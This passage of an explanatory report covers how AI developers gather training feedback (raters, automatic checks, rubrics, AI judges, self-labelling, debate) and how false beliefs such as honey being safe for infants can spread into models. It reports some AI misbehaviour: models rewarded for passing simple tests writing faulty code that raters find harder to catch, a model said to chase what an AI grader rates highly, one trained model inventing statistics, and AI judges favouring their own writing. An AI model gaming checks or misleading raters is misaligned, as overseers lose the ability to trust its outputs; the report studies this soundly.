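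Such records have gaps. For example, a rater can use a chatbot on a second phone. Detailed logs also amount to surveillance of workers, and a list of the health or political pages someone opened could reveal a lot about them. Companies could reduce the intrusion by logging only what happens inside the rating tool, replacing names with codes, and deleting the logs after a fixed period, though they could then no longer use the logs to trace how older labels were produced.

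A record showing that a rater used no synthetic content doesn't make the label correct. A rater who worked alone and consulted no machine-made pages may still believe what a grandparent said about honey and coughs, and one who asked a chatbot may have received the right answer. Records are most useful for deciding which labels to check, but checking them still requires experts or questions with known answers.

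## Assisting or replacing the raters

Developers can reduce the damage from mistaken raters by helping them judge better or by getting feedback from other sources. Developers already get much of their feedback from other sources, so raters' false belief about honey can affect only part of a new model's training.

### Where 2026 models get their feedback

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes three specialist models: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The team trained them by reinforcement learning and combined their abilities in a single model. The feedback included task-specific results and signals about human preferences and safety. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports that the later stages of training used more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and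 more than 160,000 coding questions.

Microsoft still uses human preference data to check whether better benchmark scores make its model better for users, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*. It also had people compare the model's answers with those of competing models. If these people share a false belief with the raters whose preferences shaped the training, the comparison won't reveal it.

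Other companies disclose less. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on data that included material from users and human trainers, and rewarded reasoning that led to successful outputs, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions feedback that users give through thumbs buttons, and Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 has a short section on crowd workers.

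These disclosures don't show how much feedback comes from ordinary raters and how much from experts or AI judges. In Microsoft's scheme, the honey question would presumably go to the helpfulness and safety specialist, probably the specialist most exposed to rater error.

### Rewards from automatic checks

For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's final answer with a stored solution and give a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it can run tests. If the model writes eight solutions and two pass, training makes the reasoning behind those two more likely, whether or not a person would find them persuasive.

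*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, points out that being able to check an answer doesn't determine what to reward or by how much. A developer may care about style or length as well as correctness. A check also covers only what it tests. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and others, rewarding programs for passing two simple tests produced faulty code that raters found harder to catch.

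Developers can turn some advice into questions with checkable answers, such as the age at which a child can first eat honey, and score the model's responses against an answer key instead of asking raters. A mistake in the key would lead to the wrong answer being rewarded every time, whereas raters might at least disagree. A model that answers the honey question correctly might also fail to mention the age limit to a parent who only asks how to soothe a child's cough.

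### Rubrics and experts

A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into separate criteria. A paediatrician writing one might assign five points for warning against honey before a baby's first birthday, two for explaining botulism, two for describing when to see a doctor, and one for kindness. An AI judge checks each criterion and a program adds up the points. A plain answer that meets only the first two criteria gets seven points, while a warm answer that recommends honey might get one.

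*RUBAS* (2026) reports that researchers have used rubrics for medical and scientific reasoning, following instructions, and complex conversations. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* warns that the reward then depends heavily on the judge. Specific criteria reduce this dependence. The judge has to know the facts about honey to decide whether an answer is "medically accurate", but it only has to read the answer to decide whether it warns against honey before the first birthday. People can also read and correct a rubric, which they can't do with an unexplained click.

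A rubric applies one expert's knowledge, and any mistakes the expert made, to thousands of answers. Experts know more than ordinary raters, but they may look things up with the same search engines and chatbots.

Raters also disagree when no test can settle the question. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that Claude had written. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair about 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterward, agreement rose to 68% when counting only preferences held with strong confidence.

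Some of the disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Discussion is a good way to correct misreadings, but it would do much less to correct a false claim that both people had read on the web.

### AI judges and their taste for AI writing

A developer can also ask a language model which of two answers is better and train on its preferences. In constitutional AI, for example, people write the principles and a model judges which answer follows them better. The developer decides to use a model here, unlike when a rater secretly uses a chatbot. But one model may supply millions of labels, so its mistakes are repeated across the data.

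In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour AI writing. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write alternatives. The same models then chose which item to recommend, seeing each pair of descriptions in both orders. Thirteen research assistants faced similar choices without knowing who had written each description.

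| Item and AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues treat the gap between people and models as bias, since better writing should appeal to both. The gap for products is too big to dismiss, but only six people judged each type of item, so the smaller gaps are less certain. The models they tested are also old, but *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found a similar preference for AI-written summaries, even those from smaller models.

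This bias may do little harm in ordinary rating tasks, where both answers are machine-generated. It could matter more when an AI judge compares a model's answer with an expert's, or chooses which web pages to include in a pretraining corpus.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

Using a judge from another company might not help. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data from Laurito and colleagues and found that the models mostly shared a taste for AI writing. After adjusting for how attractive each model's text was to all the judges, and how much each judge liked AI text in general, a model's extra preference for its own writing was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the underlying data are public.

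*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found much stronger self-preference in a medical test. Eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Neither the quality of the answers nor the order in which they appeared explained this.

The wider evidence on whether AI judges favour their own answers is mixed. Żatuchin cites a test of 20 judges on equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own and nine marked them down. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list. Without labels showing which model had chosen each set, self-preference disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher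 scores to sets labelled as their own, whether or not the labels were correct.

A model acting as a judge could favour its own answer because of its style or because it matches what the model learned. The second possibility is more worrying here. A model that learned from the web that honey soothes a baby's cough could write that unsafe advice and later approve it as a judge, even if the author's name were hidden.

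### Whether AI judges measure the right thing

Researchers often validate an AI judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the human scores may be poor measurements too. They give the example of SummEval, a popular collection of human ratings of summaries. The original raters scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5, but later studies asked AI judges to score summaries one at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One prompt described poor fluency as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

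A judge's agreement with human raters is especially weak evidence of its accuracy if synthetic media has misled the raters. A judge that approves the honey remedy along with most raters will correlate highly with them and still be wrong.

AI judges also do poorly on some questions that have no agreed test. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had clear, confident preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, matched those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to chance. The error bars extend about 10 points either way, so the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is much better supported than any ranking of the models.

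Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those pairs are among the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. That sample is tiny, but preference labels normally compare answers to the same prompt, so someone should test this on a larger set.

The right answers in this test were researchers' opinions, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and thought Fable 5 had too few resources to give a considered opinion. Models do much better when experiments provide the feedback. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments and learn from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power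 as the best human expert to reach the same score.

Training on an AI judge's verdicts could also teach a model to produce whatever the judge rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

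### Labels from the model's own knowledge

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, assumes that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness. It looks for labels that fit together according to the model:

1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
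2. It picks another example and asks the model to predict its label from all the others.
3. It fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true.
4. It keeps the new labels if they improve the overall score. It sometimes keeps worse ones too, but less often as the search goes on, so that an early mistake doesn't trap it.

The score is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given the others) − number of contradictions

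where α sets the importance of predictability. Suppose the examples include "honey is safe for a six-month-old" and "honey can give a baby botulism". Labelling them false and true is coherent. So is labelling them true and false, and the choice between the two depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

On checking mathematical solutions and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the method did as well as training on correct labels. On a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, it did better than training on crowdworkers' labels. GPT-4o's labels did only about as well as the crowdworkers' on that dataset, perhaps because GPT-4o had learned to judge helpfulness from human feedback.

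The team also labelled 5,000 pairs of answers this way and used them to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained using Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But a production reward model gave the scores, and if people's preferences had shaped that model, the comparison would not detect problems that people overlook.

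The method can't discover a preference that the model has no reason to expect. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. A company would therefore still need people to specify any unusual preferences.

A false belief that the model learned from the web is a more serious problem. The method's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, and the researchers think this is because they fit the model's own understanding better. The method's mistakes may therefore tend to be ones the model already believes. The TruthfulQA result suggests that a model can often recognise popular mistakes, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the test had been in the model's pretraining data.

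Removing the raters makes the pretraining corpus more important. Microsoft AI used no synthetic data to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove AI-generated text from the data it collected. These precautions would be even more useful to a developer who let the model label its own training data.

### When AI help makes raters more accurate

Wen and colleagues still expect people to check whether a model has understood their principles, possibly with AI help. A model could point out possible faults in an answer, or two models could argue opposite sides while the rater decides.

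Whether such help works depends partly on how often the answers are right. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged answers to difficult exam questions, and half of the answers were wrong. The table estimates how often people would judge correctly if a different share of the answers were right, assuming the acceptance rates from the experiment stayed the same.

| What raters see | 90% of answers right | 50% right | 10% right |
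|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 59% | 53% | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Arguments for and against | 66% | 60% | 55% |

A one-sided argument helps most when the model is usually right, and is slightly worse than no help when the model is usually wrong. Arguments for both sides help in all three cases. The groups were small, but two-sided help seems safer when a developer doesn't know which subjects the model gets wrong.

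Debate could also bring out information a single adviser would leave out. Even if both models had learned that honey was a good remedy, the one told to argue against it would have a reason to mention botulism. The rater would still need to tell real evidence from invented, and the reading model that Wen, Zhong and others trained had learned to make up statistics.

A company could instead give raters a fixed set of reliable pages so they wouldn't have to search a polluted web, but this doesn't guarantee better labels either. Raters in that experiment had the passage that settled each question and still approved many wrong answers, perhaps because it was too long to read carefully in the time allowed. A short extract would be easier to use, but a person or model would have to choose it, and a poor choice could mislead every rater who saw it.
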